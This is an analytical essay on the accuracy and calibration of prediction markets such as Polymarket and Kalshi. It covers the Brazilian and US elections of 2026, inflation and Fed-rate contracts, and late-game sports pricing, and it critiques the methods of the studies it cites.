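Traders and pollsters disagreed about this election for weeks. In September, Flávio was the favourite on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the British exchange Smarkets, while polls showed a tie (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Election*). He won the first round on 4 October with about 47% of the vote. The next day, traders gave him about an 85% chance of winning the runoff on Polymarket and 82% on Kalshi (Petrov, 2026, *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil's Runoff*). On the eve of the runoff his chance was 83%, up from 76.7% a day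 earlier, although the polling firm Datafolha still had the two men tied at 50% each (The Rio Times, 2026, *Brazil Bettors Back Flávio Bolsonaro at 83%*).

On polling day, 25 October, Flávio's price on Polymarket fell by 19 points. Silva (2026) examined the trades, the order book and earlier vote nights in *Why Flávio's Odds Collapsed on Polymarket*, but could not rule out every explanation. Mendoza (2026) reported in *Bettors Back Lula at 91%, Expect Close Finish* that at 7.20 p.m. Lula's chance was 91% on both Polymarket and Kalshi, while the official count stood at 50.4% to 49.6%. Lula won with 51.79%.

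The forecast and the handling of the count should be judged separately. Before the vote, traders priced Lula as a clear underdog although the polls showed a tie, and he won by 3.6 points. During the count, they gave him a 91% chance of winning when less than a point separated the candidates. His final share was higher than his share in the partial count, so the outstanding votes must have favoured him. If he had 50.4% with 80% of the votes counted, he won about 57% of the rest. The 91% price is consistent with traders having considered where the remaining votes would come from, which many seem not to have done in 2020.

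The evidence that the market handled partial information well is limited to a few readings, and a price can favour the eventual winner and still be too high. Perhaps 75% was the correct figure at 7.20. But the readings show no early move in the wrong direction, and a trader who remembered 2022 would have known which way the late votes might lean.

Lula's win is only weak evidence against the markets, because a candidate with a 20% chance should win one time in five. The Irish Times makes this point in the title of *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026). There were also reasons to favour Flávio. According to *Lula's upset not indicative of prediction market flaws, experts say* (Rybaltowski, 2026), he needed only about 3 more points than he had in the first round, and since 1989 no candidate had won after finishing second in that round.

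EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula's Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026) reports a dissenting view from a Polymarket user, who said amateurs betting against Lula had pushed Flávio's price too high. If so, professionals passed up a large expected profit, since a contract that costs 17 cents and has a 35% chance of paying a dollar roughly doubles the buyer's money on average. They may have lacked the money or the nerve to correct the price, but the user made the claim after the result was known, when such judgements are easy.

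Another surprise that year came in August, when Milwaukee County executive David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Polymarket and Kalshi had both given his rival Francesca Hong about a 95% chance (Fortune, 2026). Every recent poll had shown her at least 20 points ahead, according to Talking Points Memo's *'Prediction' Markets Get Trounced in Hong's Defeat* (2026), so traders had mostly repeated the pollsters' mistake. The night ended with a long wait for absentee ballots from Milwaukee County. Anyone still holding Hong's contract had reason to worry about those ballots, because Crowley ran the county.

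Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that adds Serbia to the list of upsets. Three upsets in a year may not be a pattern, because losing favourites get more coverage than winning ones.

### The American midterms of 2026

A few hours before the first polls closed on 3 November 2026, the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate was 72.4% on Kalshi and 74% on Polymarket. By 8.40 p.m. Eastern time, when people in the western states were still voting, it was 98% on both (Austin, 2026, *Senate Basically a Done Deal, Prediction Markets Say*). The Democrats won both the Senate and the House.

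For the market's probability of Democrats winning the Senate to rise from 73% to 98% in one evening, Bayes' rule requires the early results to have been about 18 times as likely if they were going to win as if they were not. Early results can be that informative when polling errors are similar across states, because a few fully counted counties in the east then reveal a lot about the west. The same reasoning from Florida's results misled traders in 2020, but this time it was right, and Democrats won seats in states as Republican as Texas. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, told Reuters that the markets were "quick to react in real time" as votes came in (*Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026).

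*Four parties and a funeral* (Crilly, 2026), which covered the evening's parties in Washington, similarly described Kalshi as early all night while established forecasters hesitated. As in 2016, this compares the market with people who had more to lose from a mistake.

The markets got some individual races wrong. Reuters singled out South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham. An unnamed person also told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. If that means the favourite won 98% of the time, it is not very impressive, because most American races have an obvious winner months in advance. It would be more informative to know how accurate the forecasts were in close races, and whether favourites priced at 90% won nine times out of ten.

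The movement test gives very different results for the four nights with usable readings:

| Contract | Readings in cents | Movement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Biden, 2020 | 65, 22, 75, 100 | 2.3 |
| Trump, 2024 | 57, 95, 100 | 0.6 |
| Lula, 2026 | 17, 91, 100 | 3.9 |
| Democratic Senate, 2026 | 72, 98, 100 | 0.3 |

Lula's contract has the highest ratio, though nothing suggests that traders mishandled that count. On a single night, the ratio mostly measures how surprising the result was, so any upset produces a high one. If Lula's price had gone straight from 17 cents to a dollar, the ratio would have been even higher, at 4.9. The four contracts together have a ratio of 1.6, but they supply only about a quarter of the data that Augenblick and Rabin recommend, and they were chosen because journalists found them interesting.

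### Markets and forecasters

After the midterms, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote that the crowd had beaten "the elites". Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight and now runs Silver Bulletin, replied, "Give me a break." *Kalshi's Curious Credit Grab* (LoGiurato, 2026) reported that forecasters complained Kalshi was promoting a track record that largely belonged to others. The forecasters' models are public, so anyone can read one and trade on it the same day.

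A New York Times comparison found that prediction markets did no better than forecasts based on polls and similar data for most of the campaign, but did better as election day approached and the forecasts became outdated, according to the passages in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) also found that markets mostly beat late polls at naming the winners of several key races. These results are roughly what one would expect if traders start from the published models and add what they learn afterwards. But traders who worked independently and happened to be equally accurate would produce the same results, so these comparisons cannot show how much traders copied the models.

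G. Elliott Morris, whose site FiftyPlusOne scored best over the whole campaign, describes the comparison in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026). The Times calculated Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, for individual races. Markets scored better than FiftyPlusOne in the final days. Morris adds that on every day from 1 August, his site gave the Democrats a better chance of winning the Senate than either market did. This is a weaker argument because Senate control is a single outcome, and the forecaster most confident in the winning side always looks best on a single outcome, even if that confidence was unjustified.

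All of this concerns forecasts made before the count, and a market can be good at those but poor at forecasting during the count, or the reverse. Brazil's traders had the wrong favourite on Saturday and the right one by Sunday evening. In 2020, traders favoured the eventual winner for months but stopped favouring him for a few hours on election night.

Copying makes it hard to measure how well the market responds during those hours. The obvious benchmark for a vote count is a newspaper's live model, but traders watch the same model and many of them trade on it. If the model overstates how far a surprise in Florida carries over to Wisconsin, the price will contain the same error at almost the same moment. An updating regression would then show a slope close to 1, and the market would appear to have responded perfectly. Auld and Linton avoided this problem by building their own model after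 the referendum, so traders could not have seen it on the night.

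## Economic releases and interest-rate decisions

Election results emerge over hours, but an inflation figure comes out all at once, at 8.30 a.m. Traders can't overreact to it in contracts on the figure itself, because a contract that should be worth $1 can't rise above that price.

Traders can overreact before an economic release by reading too much into last month's figure, a related statistic or a rumour. They can also overreact after the release, in contracts on the next interest-rate decision of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank. The Fed meets eight times a year to set a target range for its main interest rate, the federal funds rate, and usually moves it in steps of a quarter of a percentage point.

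### From a ladder of contracts to a distribution

Kalshi's thresholds for each figure form a ladder. Suppose these are the prices on the evening before an imaginary release of annual inflation:

| Contract | Price in cents | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.7% | 95 | 15% for a figure of 2.8% |
| Above 2.8% | 80 | 45% for 2.9% |
| Above 2.9% | 35 | 25% for 3.0% |
| Above 3.0% | 10 | 7% for 3.1% |
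| Above 3.1% | 3 | 3% for 3.2% or more |

The statistics office rounds to one decimal place, so a figure above 2.8% but not above 2.9% must be 2.9%. Its probability is the difference between the two prices, 80 − 35 = 45%. The probability of a figure of 2.7% or less is 5%. The most likely figure (the mode) is 2.9%, and the probability-weighted average is about 2.92%.

Prices on a real ladder of threshold contracts can be imprecise or out of date. Six days before the monthly inflation figure for April 2025, Bürgi and colleagues recorded the order book for the "above 0.3%" contract. Sellers asked 32 cents, buyers offered 28, and the last trade was at 28. Only about $34 worth of contracts was on sale at 32 cents. Contracts far from the likely outcome trade less often, so their last price can be days old. A contract with a higher threshold can then appear to cost more than one with a lower threshold,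 which would imply a negative probability that the figure falls between them.

Diercks and colleagues use the price of each contract's last trade of the day, carrying the previous price forward if nobody traded. They start at the most likely outcome and work outwards, so that stale prices at the edges cannot distort the centre. They also tried the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, but it produced larger forecasting errors, probably because spreads at the edges are wide. Swanson, Wang and Wu (2025), in *The Effects of Monetary Policy on Macroeconomic Expectations*, instead choose the closest set of prices that never rises as the threshold increases, giving more weight to contracts that traded more.

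### How accurate the forecasts are

Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts on the day of release with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists taken shortly beforehand. The table gives the average size of their errors in percentage points. Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, and core inflation leaves out food and energy.

| Figure | Consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
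|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Only Kalshi's median and mode for headline inflation differ significantly from the consensus, and only at the 10% level. On a second measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, Kalshi's mean for headline inflation beats the consensus at the 5% level. That makes three significant results in 18 comparisons, when chance would produce about two at the 10% level. The annual inflation contracts began only in November 2022, so there were at most about 40 releases to compare. Traders can also read the consensus before they trade, so they should do at least as well.

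The study found that on the day before every Fed meeting since 2022, the median and mode of Kalshi's distribution matched the rate the Fed then chose. Federal funds futures, which large investors use to bet on the average rate over a month, had an average error of 0.01 points on the day of the meeting. The difference in accuracy between the two is significant at the 5% level.

This comparison favours Kalshi because a futures price reflects an average, which is slightly off whenever traders have any doubt left. If they see a 96% chance of a quarter-point cut and a 4% chance of no change, the average misses by 0.01 points even when the cut comes. The mode is exactly right whenever the most likely outcome happens. Kalshi's mean had the same average error as the futures. Kalshi's advantage in the comparison comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when traders were divided between a quarter-point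 cut and a half-point cut. Kalshi's traders leaned towards half a point and were right.

An older market produced similar results. In October 2002, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began auctioning contracts on American economic statistics, usually on the morning of the release. Gürkaynak and Wolfers (2007), in *Macroeconomic Derivatives*, studied the first 153 releases, which covered jobs (33), business confidence (30), retail sales (26) and new claims for unemployment benefit (64). The auctions' average error was about 5% smaller than that of a survey of forecasters, but the difference was not significant. When they used both forecasts to predict the figures, the auction forecast carried significant weight and the survey added nothing. However, the survey could be up to a week old by the time of the auction.

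### Are the probabilities right?

A forecast can be accurate on average while the probabilities around it are wrong. Breen's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* reports that a sceptical analysis published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists, concluded that Kalshi's prices "should not be interpreted as unbiased probability estimates".

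The research behind that analysis is the study by Bürgi and colleagues, who found favourite-longshot bias in economic contracts as well as in most other categories. For 24,405 prices of economic contracts, taken up to ten days before the market closed, they estimated

outcome − price = −0.98 + 0.034 × price,

with everything in cents. The slope is significant at the 1% level. By this equation, a contract at 95 cents pays out 97% of the time and one at 3 cents only 2% of the time. The imaginary ladder therefore makes extreme figures look too likely. It puts the chance of 2.7% or less at 5%, when the equation gives just under 3%. These are small corrections, although 1 cent is a third of the price to someone who pays 3 cents.

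Gürkaynak and Wolfers found no such bias. They sorted 2,235 auction contracts into 20 groups by price, and the share that paid out did not differ significantly from the price in any group. But the groups averaged only about 110 contracts each, so the typical random error was 2 points for contracts at 5 cents and more for those at 50. A bias as small as Kalshi's would not have shown up. They also calculated that buyers' wish to insure themselves would barely affect prices, raising the price of an unlikely jobs outcome from 2.5 cents to about 2.6 even for quite cautious investors.

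Diercks and colleagues found that low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than Kalshi's distributions implied, a bias at the edge of statistical significance. The same test showed no significant bias for core inflation or interest rates. The Fed study and the CEPR analysis therefore disagree more about how much a bias of a few points matters than about the evidence. For someone following inflation news, this bias matters little in the middle of the ladder and more at the edges.

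### Overreaction before the release

Last month's figure is the most obvious thing for traders to overreact to. If they do, a figure above the forecast should make the next forecast too high, so forecasts would tend to alternate between too low and too high. Gürkaynak and Wolfers looked for this pattern in both a survey of forecasters and the auction forecasts. In retail sales, when the survey was too low by 1 point, it was on average too high by 0.5 points the next month. The auction forecast showed a reversal of 0.38 points, significant only at the 10% level. Across all four statistics, the pattern was significant for the survey but not for the auctions. Traders may have avoided the forecasters' mistake, or made a milder version that 153 releases are too few to detect.

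On Kalshi, the previous month's inflation surprise mainly affects the probability traders assign to high inflation. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) examined the ladders for 46 headline and 39 core inflation releases, from 30 days to one hour before each release. When the previous figure was 0.1 percentage points above the economists' consensus, traders put the chance of monthly inflation above 0.3% about 4.7 percentage points higher, after controlling for the current consensus. Their average forecast did not move away from the consensus.

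Whether that extra caution is excessive depends on how often high inflation followed. In the third of ladders with the highest probability of monthly inflation above 0.4% an hour before the release, that probability averaged 60.5%, and inflation exceeded 0.4% in 57.7% of cases. With 26 cases, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. But this group includes both releases that followed a surprise and releases that did not, so traders could still have overreacted to surprises.

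In the lowest third, the probability was zero, yet inflation exceeded 0.4% in two of 26 cases. Kalshi contracts cannot trade below 1 cent, so the zeros probably come from the way Angelini fills in the edges of a ladder. The "one hour before" prices can be old because Angelini uses the latest ones available, which were about six hours old on average across all horizons. Data like these cannot show how traders respond to a rumour or a leak in the last minutes.

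It is hard to tell from a single episode whether traders overreacted or underreacted, because other news arrives in the meantime. Diercks and colleagues show that traders' forecast for May 2025 inflation jumped in early April, amid news about trade policy, and soon came back down. The reversal may reflect an initial overreaction, or the improvement in trade news during those weeks, which would have lowered a correct forecast too. Later, after April's inflation turned out lower than expected, the May forecast kept drifting down, either because traders had underreacted to the April figure or because they were responding to newer data.

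### How rate contracts respond

Suppose the inflation figure comes out at 3.1%. The four contracts up to and including "above 3.0%" go to $1, and "above 3.1%" goes to zero. The "above 3.0%" contract has risen from 10 cents to $1, and the whole move is correct.

The harder question is how far the rate contracts should move. Diercks and colleagues define the surprise as the published figure minus the consensus and estimate

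change in expected rate = 0.007 + 0.32 × surprise,

both in percentage points. If the consensus was 2.9%, the surprise is 0.2 points, and traders on average raise the rate they expect by 0.064 points because of it. Suppose the Fed will either cut by a quarter point or do nothing, and on the evening before, "no change" costs 40 cents. To raise the expected rate by 0.064 points, the chance of a cut has to fall by 0.064/0.25, or about 26 points. "No change" therefore goes to 66 cents.

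The estimate uses 113 observations, but there were fewer than 50 monthly releases in the period. The study must therefore count several future Fed meetings for each release, and the rate contracts for those meetings tend to move together. Its standard errors do not appear to account for this. If the observations for each release were perfectly correlated, the standard errors should be about 60% larger, but the response to inflation would still be clearly significant.

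The response to a second inflation measure, the PCE index, is less certain. It was about one twenty-fifth as large as the response to the first and was reported as significant at the 5% level. A small response makes sense because people can work out much of the PCE figure from data already published.

The effect of jobs reports is less clear. When employment growth beat the consensus by 100,000, the expected rate rose by about 0.05 points, but this estimate, based on 108 observations, is not statistically significant. Diercks and colleagues suggest that traders thought the Fed cared more about inflation in those years. Traders still followed the jobs reports, though. Swanson and colleagues found that trading in contracts on the nearest Fed meeting was about five times its normal level on jobs days, compared with four times on inflation days. The same report includes the unemployment rate,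 so a strong employment number may not raise the expected rate if the unemployment rate suggests a weaker labor market.

Surprises that raised inflation moved the expected rate about four times as far as surprises that lowered inflation. Diercks and colleagues did not test whether this difference is significant. Even a significant difference would not by itself show overreaction, because the Fed may have been readier to respond to high inflation than to low.

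### Speeches, statements and press conferences

In the weeks before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, two of its governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, made remarks that traders took as favouring lower rates. The chance of a cut rose to 25% on Kalshi. A stronger-than-expected jobs report then pushed the chance of no change above 90%, and the Fed left the rate unchanged. The reversal came with new information, so it does not show that the first move was too large.

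The Fed explains each decision in a written statement and then at a press conference. In 94 observations on later meetings, Diercks and colleagues found that surprises in the statement moved the expected rate significantly, while surprises at the press conference had an effect close to zero on average. By contrast, Acosta, Ajello and colleagues (2025), whose measures of surprise Diercks and colleagues use, found that press conferences affect most asset prices more than statements do.

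Kalshi's traders may therefore underreact to press conferences. But the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect of a press conference could be about three-quarters that of a statement. The contracts also reach only about six months ahead, and a press conference may give more information about rates after that.

A comparison with the futures market also hints that Kalshi adjusts slowly. After the Fed signalled in late July 2024 that it would likely cut rates in September, the expected year-end rate fell sharply in the futures market and more gradually on Kalshi. In early April 2025, Kalshi's forecast for June again fell less than the futures forecast, but this time Kalshi's turned out to be more accurate, so a gap between the two markets does not by itself show which one is wrong.

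### The first minutes after a release

None of this evidence shows whether rate contracts overshoot in the first minutes after a release. Diercks and colleagues measure each change from the end of one day to the end of the next. In the imaginary release, "no change" might jump from 40 cents to 75 by 8.35 and slip back to 66 by the evening, or it might reach only 50 by 8.35 and climb to 66 during the afternoon. If 66 cents is right, the first path is an overreaction and the second an underreaction, but the measured change would be a rise of 26 cents in both cases.

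The evening price need not be right either. If traders misjudge how much the Fed cares about inflation, the error can last until the next meeting. A fall from 75 to 66 cents could also have a good reason, such as a speech at noon. One reversal is therefore weak evidence, and a researcher would need many releases to estimate

later change = a + b × first change,

where the first change runs from just before the release to 8.35 and the later change from 8.35 to the evening. A negative b means that prices overshoot. The first path gives −9/35, or about −0.26.

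The number of releases this requires depends on how much other news moves the price. If first changes typically measure 10 points and unrelated later changes 6, the standard error of b is 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of releases. Three years of monthly releases would be enough to detect a reversal of a fifth of the first change, but detecting a reversal of a tenth would take 12 years. Errors in the 8.35 price make detection harder because they look like reversals.

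Swanson and colleagues describe how one contract reacted when the Fed raised its rate by an unexpectedly large three-quarters of a point in June 2022. The contract, on a rate above 2.25% after the July meeting, had traded at about 10 cents in May. It jumped to about 80 cents within minutes of the announcement and drifted a little higher over the next six weeks. There was no sign of a lasting reversal, but a correctly priced 80-cent contract also rises most of the time.

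The larger obstacle in those years was thin trading. From July 2021 to January 2025, on days when it traded at all, the typical rate contract traded twice, for a total of $164. Contracts close to the likely outcome were busier, especially after news, but many had no meaningful price at 8.35. Gürkaynak and Wolfers looked at a short window, from five minutes before a release to 25 minutes after it, but only for shares and government bonds. They also took a single reading after the release, which would miss an overshoot that lasted ten minutes.

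Trading volume has since grown greatly, reaching nearly 100 million for the Fed's September 2025 meeting alone. Kalshi records the time and price of every trade, so researchers can now run the test for the busiest contracts.

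## How accurate prices are in the last hours across thousands of contracts

One inflation release or one election night cannot show whether prices are calibrated, so researchers pool thousands of contracts. They often condense the result into a calibration slope, b, which they estimate from

log-odds of paying out = a + b × log-odds of the price.

Prices are calibrated if a is 0 and b is 1. If b is 2 instead, contracts at 70 cents pay out 84% of the time, so their prices are too close to 50 cents. If b is 0.5, they pay out 60% of the time, so their prices are too extreme.

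### Prices far from the end

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) used 512,612 trades from 1,787 Intrade markets, most of which were open for months. Contracts priced at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. For political contracts, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The gap between prices and payout rates was larger more than 100 days before expiry than it was later.

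Page and Clemen attribute the effect of time to the cost of locking up money. Someone who wants a 10% return for waiting will buy at 80 cents only if they put the chance above 88%. The same person will bet against the event, which costs 20 cents, only if they put the chance below 78%. People with estimates between those two figures stay out. Most of that range is above the 80-cent price, so the favourite usually loses more buyers than sellers, and its price falls towards 50 cents. A long shot's price rises for the same reason.

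Waiting costs almost nothing in the final hours, so this bias should have disappeared by then. Page and Clemen's fitted equation gives a calibration slope at expiry of about 1.0 for miscellaneous subjects and 1.1 for sport, but 1.5 for politics, so the political bias must have another cause. Page and Clemen suggest that more people may try to manipulate political prices, but they did not test this.

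### Kalshi prices by subject

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It gives separate calibration slopes for six subjects on Kalshi, using trades between 5 and 95 cents:

| Time to close | Politics | Sport | Crypto | Finance | Weather | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
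| 1–3 hours | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| 3–6 hours | 1.32 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 6–12 hours | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 12–24 hours | 1.48 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2–7 days | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Over a month | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.96 |

Political prices are too close to 50% at almost every point before the contract ends. A curve fitted without the log-odds formula shows the same pattern, with political contracts at 75 cents paying out about 89% of the time and weather contracts at the same price about 69%. On Polymarket, the average political slope was 1.45, excluding the last three hours because recorded trade times can be off by about three hours.

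The political slope of 0.93 between one and three hours comes from an unusual mix of contracts, not a sudden improvement. Contracts on the Trump administration made up 63% of those trades and had a slope of 1.08. A few contracts on the outgoing Biden administration had a slope slightly below zero, so the expensive ones paid out no more often than the cheap ones. Contracts on the Electoral College still had a slope of 1.81.

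The millions of political trades concern only 850 events, so they contain far less information than their number suggests. Grouping trades by event makes the typical standard error about 50 times larger, and about half of the variation between slopes is then noise. Even 850 may overstate the number of independent events, because one national polling error can decide many state races. The data also end before strong favourites lost in Brazil and Wisconsin in 2026, and including those upsets would lower the slope.

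The table groups trades by the time left until trading closes, so its top rows show little about election nights. If a contract stays open until officials certify the result or the winner takes office, election night falls weeks before the close, and that night's trades appear near the bottom of the table.

Bürgi and colleagues measured the prices of 46,282 Kalshi contracts at 24-hour intervals leading up to the last trade. The average error shrank every day, most sharply on the last, but the favourite-longshot bias did not. When they regressed the outcome minus the price on the price, the slope was 0.038 ten days before the last trade and 0.036 at the last trade. Perfectly calibrated prices would give a slope of zero. The last-trade regression implies that 5-cent contracts paid out about 3% of the time and 95-cent contracts about 96%. Prices become more accurate because there is less left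 to find out, and this can happen without better calibration.

In weather contracts, Bürgi and colleagues also found favourites slightly too cheap, whereas *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds them too expensive in the last two days. The range of prices may explain the difference. About two-thirds of the prices in the Bürgi study were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, and a straight line fitted mainly to those prices is unreliable for a contract at 75 cents.

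### Temperature contracts

Weather favourites on Polymarket were also too expensive. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 8.5 million trades on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Each city and day usually had 7 to 11 contracts, each covering one temperature range, and exactly one paid out. They averaged the trade prices at 11 points between 48 hours and 1 hour before the day's temperature peak.

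Six hours before the peak, contracts between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 points less often than their prices implied, so an 85-cent favourite won about 75% of the time. The overpricing was strongest during the final 12 hours. Contracts below 10 cents were about 0.9 points too expensive 48 hours before the peak and slightly too cheap in the last few hours. This change makes sense because the prices for one day should add up to about a dollar, so if the favourite is 10 points too expensive, the other six to ten contracts must be too cheap by 1 to 1.7 points each on average.

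Qiu and Qiu found these errors in data up to May, then used July data to test a rule of buying "no" against favourites in the final 12 hours. The 184 bets returned 51% after fees, but only 38 won, and the 95% confidence interval for the return runs from 2% to 103%. The return does not account for the spread. Favourites this strong are uncommon, so correcting their prices made no clear difference to the accuracy of the whole temperature forecast.

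### The last ten minutes of a game

Moshrefi sorted 23 million Kalshi trades on professional basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from spring 2026 by the time left until the market closed. Between 30 minutes and 4 hours before the close, prices were close to calibrated in all three sports. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope was 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and 4.56 in hockey. Those slopes imply that a 30-cent contract wins 20%, 15% and 2% of the time, respectively. The hockey data are even more extreme than the fitted slope, with a calibration curve that looks like a step. Contracts between 10 and 40 cents almost never won, and those well above 50 cents almost always did.

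If these had been ordinary trading opportunities, anyone who bought the leading team at 65 cents would have gained more than 50% within ten minutes, at almost no risk. Professional traders are unlikely to have passed up such a profit.

Trailing teams won less often than their prices implied, so their contracts were too expensive and the leading teams' contracts were too cheap. Moshrefi suggests that traders who hold the losing side overpay for the winning side to limit their losses, but this would push prices in the opposite direction. So would panic selling of losing contracts. Moshrefi says the data cannot rule out other explanations, such as informed traders leaving or uninformed ones arriving late.

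Page (2012), in *‘It ain’t over till it's over.’ Yogi Berra bias on prediction markets*, found that traders overestimated the losing team's chance of recovering in the last minutes of sporting events. Overpaying for a possible comeback would make the losing team's price too high.

However, part of the pattern would appear even if every price were correct. Nobody watching a game knows exactly when it will end, so "the last ten minutes" can be identified only afterwards. Suppose a hockey team is a goal down near the end. It has a 12% chance of equalising, and then an even chance of winning in overtime, so 6 cents is the correct price. Out of 1,000 trades in this situation:

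| What happens | Trades | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team does not equalise, and the game ends within ten minutes | 880 | 0 | 0% |
| The team equalises, and overtime takes the game past ten minutes | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| All trades | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

Only the first row enters the last-ten-minutes sample. The trades in the second row move to the group from 10 to 30 minutes before the close. A researcher would see 6-cent contracts that never win in the last-ten-minutes sample and conclude that traders had overpaid. Moshrefi does not discuss overtime or the problem of sorting trades by an end time known only later.

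In basketball, the effect is smaller because a trailing team can win without overtime. Suppose a team has an 8% chance of winning in normal time and a 14% chance of reaching overtime, where it would have an even chance of winning. The correct price is 15 cents, but if overtime games are left out, the team wins only 8 times in 86, or 9%. Moshrefi's slope for basketball gives 6% at that price, so with these invented chances the sorting error would account for more than half of the gap between 15% and 6%. The error can arise in baseball even without extra innings, because there is no clock and a comeback makes the game longer. If a trailing team makes its final outs quickly, its trades fall in the last ten minutes and are counted, but a long rally would put the same trades outside the sample.

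The sorting error cannot explain the whole step in hockey. A team that scores three goals an hour on average has a 39% chance of scoring in ten minutes. If that team is a goal down, its contract should cost at most about 20 cents, or somewhat more if it replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Prices of 30 or 40 cents this late in a game should therefore mostly come from level games. In sudden-death overtime, a goal by either team ends the game, so leaving out the longer games does not favour either side. Contracts priced at 40 cents should still win about 40% of the time, but in the data they almost never did.

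Trades after the winning goal could explain this part. As the loser's price falls from 50 cents to zero, everyone who buys at 40, 30 or 20 cents loses, while everyone who buys the winner's contract on its way up wins. This makes the win rate jump at 50 cents. Moshrefi says the market closes when the game ends, but if trading continued for even a minute or two, such trades could make up much of a ten-minute sample.

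Researchers could check both explanations by sorting trades by the game clock and dropping those made after the final score. Until someone does, the step is weak evidence of a trading mistake. Some real error is still plausible in basketball, because Angelini and De Angelis used the game clock and found that prices responded least in the last minutes of close games. Moshrefi's finding of good calibration in mid-game is much safer, because overtime seldom lasts long enough to matter when the groups are 60 or 150 minutes wide.

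### Other studies that count back from the end

The temperature study may have a similar problem. Qiu and Qiu do not say whether they count hours back from the usual time of the peak or from the actual one. If they use the actual one, their sample would contain too many losing favourites. Suppose that at 2 p.m. the day's high so far is 24 degrees, and the contract for that range costs 85 cents. If the temperature rises no further, the favourite wins, but the trade is left out because the peak has already passed. If it reaches 26 degrees at 3 p.m., the favourite loses, and the trade is counted as one hour before the peak. This bias should matter most in the last few hours, when traders are unsure whether the peak has passed. It is a less convincing explanation for an error of 10 points six hours before the peak, usually in the morning.

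In the study by Bürgi and colleagues, a contract's last trade can also be identified only after trading has ended. If the chances of a 5-cent contract suddenly improve, people trade it again, and 5 cents is no longer its last price. Last trades at 5 cents therefore come disproportionately from contracts whose chances never improved. Prices from two or more days earlier are less exposed to this problem and show a bias of about the same size, so the problem probably does not account for the whole bias.

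*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), which studies how locked-up money affects prices, also counts back from each market's actual closing date. This is risky for contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, because they may close as soon as the event happens. Every contract that closes early this way pays a dollar, including those that correctly traded at 10 cents in the last hour because the event was a surprise.

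### Whether heavier trading helps

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring from times that traders know in advance. Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008) measured time from the scheduled start of each event. About every half hour between March 2003 and October 2006, Tetlock recorded prices and standing offers for one-day sports and stock-index contracts on TradeSports, an online exchange.

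Tetlock sorted the contracts by their spreads, the amount on offer and the volume traded so far. Under all three measures of liquidity, more liquid contracts were no better calibrated. Their prices also tended to be closer to 50 cents, which Tetlock interprets as a sign that they contained less information. But a price near 50 may simply mean that the event is still uncertain. To separate these explanations, Tetlock used changes in liquidity that came from unrelated events on the same exchange. In four of six tests, higher liquidity still led to significantly less informative prices.

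Tetlock's explanation is that makers left too many offers standing while news arrived. During busy trading after an event began, takers gained slightly more than 1% at the makers' expense. Before the start, makers gained about 1%. Trading in the same direction as the previous taker during those busy spells would also have made money before fees, so prices had not fully absorbed the information in the previous trade.

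Newer studies mostly support the finding on calibration. Page and Clemen found no significant effect of volume. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, the favourite-longshot slope was 0.045 in the least traded fifth of contracts and between 0.032 and 0.039 in the other four, with no steady improvement as volume rose. However, they sorted contracts by final volume, which also depends on later events, because a contest that stays close attracts more trading. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets were made at worse-calibrated prices, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. It finds no reliable difference on Polymarket.

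Makers' returns have changed more. Bürgi and colleagues found that makers on Kalshi lost about 10% of the price of the average contract and takers lost 31%, but according to Bartlett, makers there now profit. These results cover the whole life of a contract, so makers may still lose money in the seconds after a goal.

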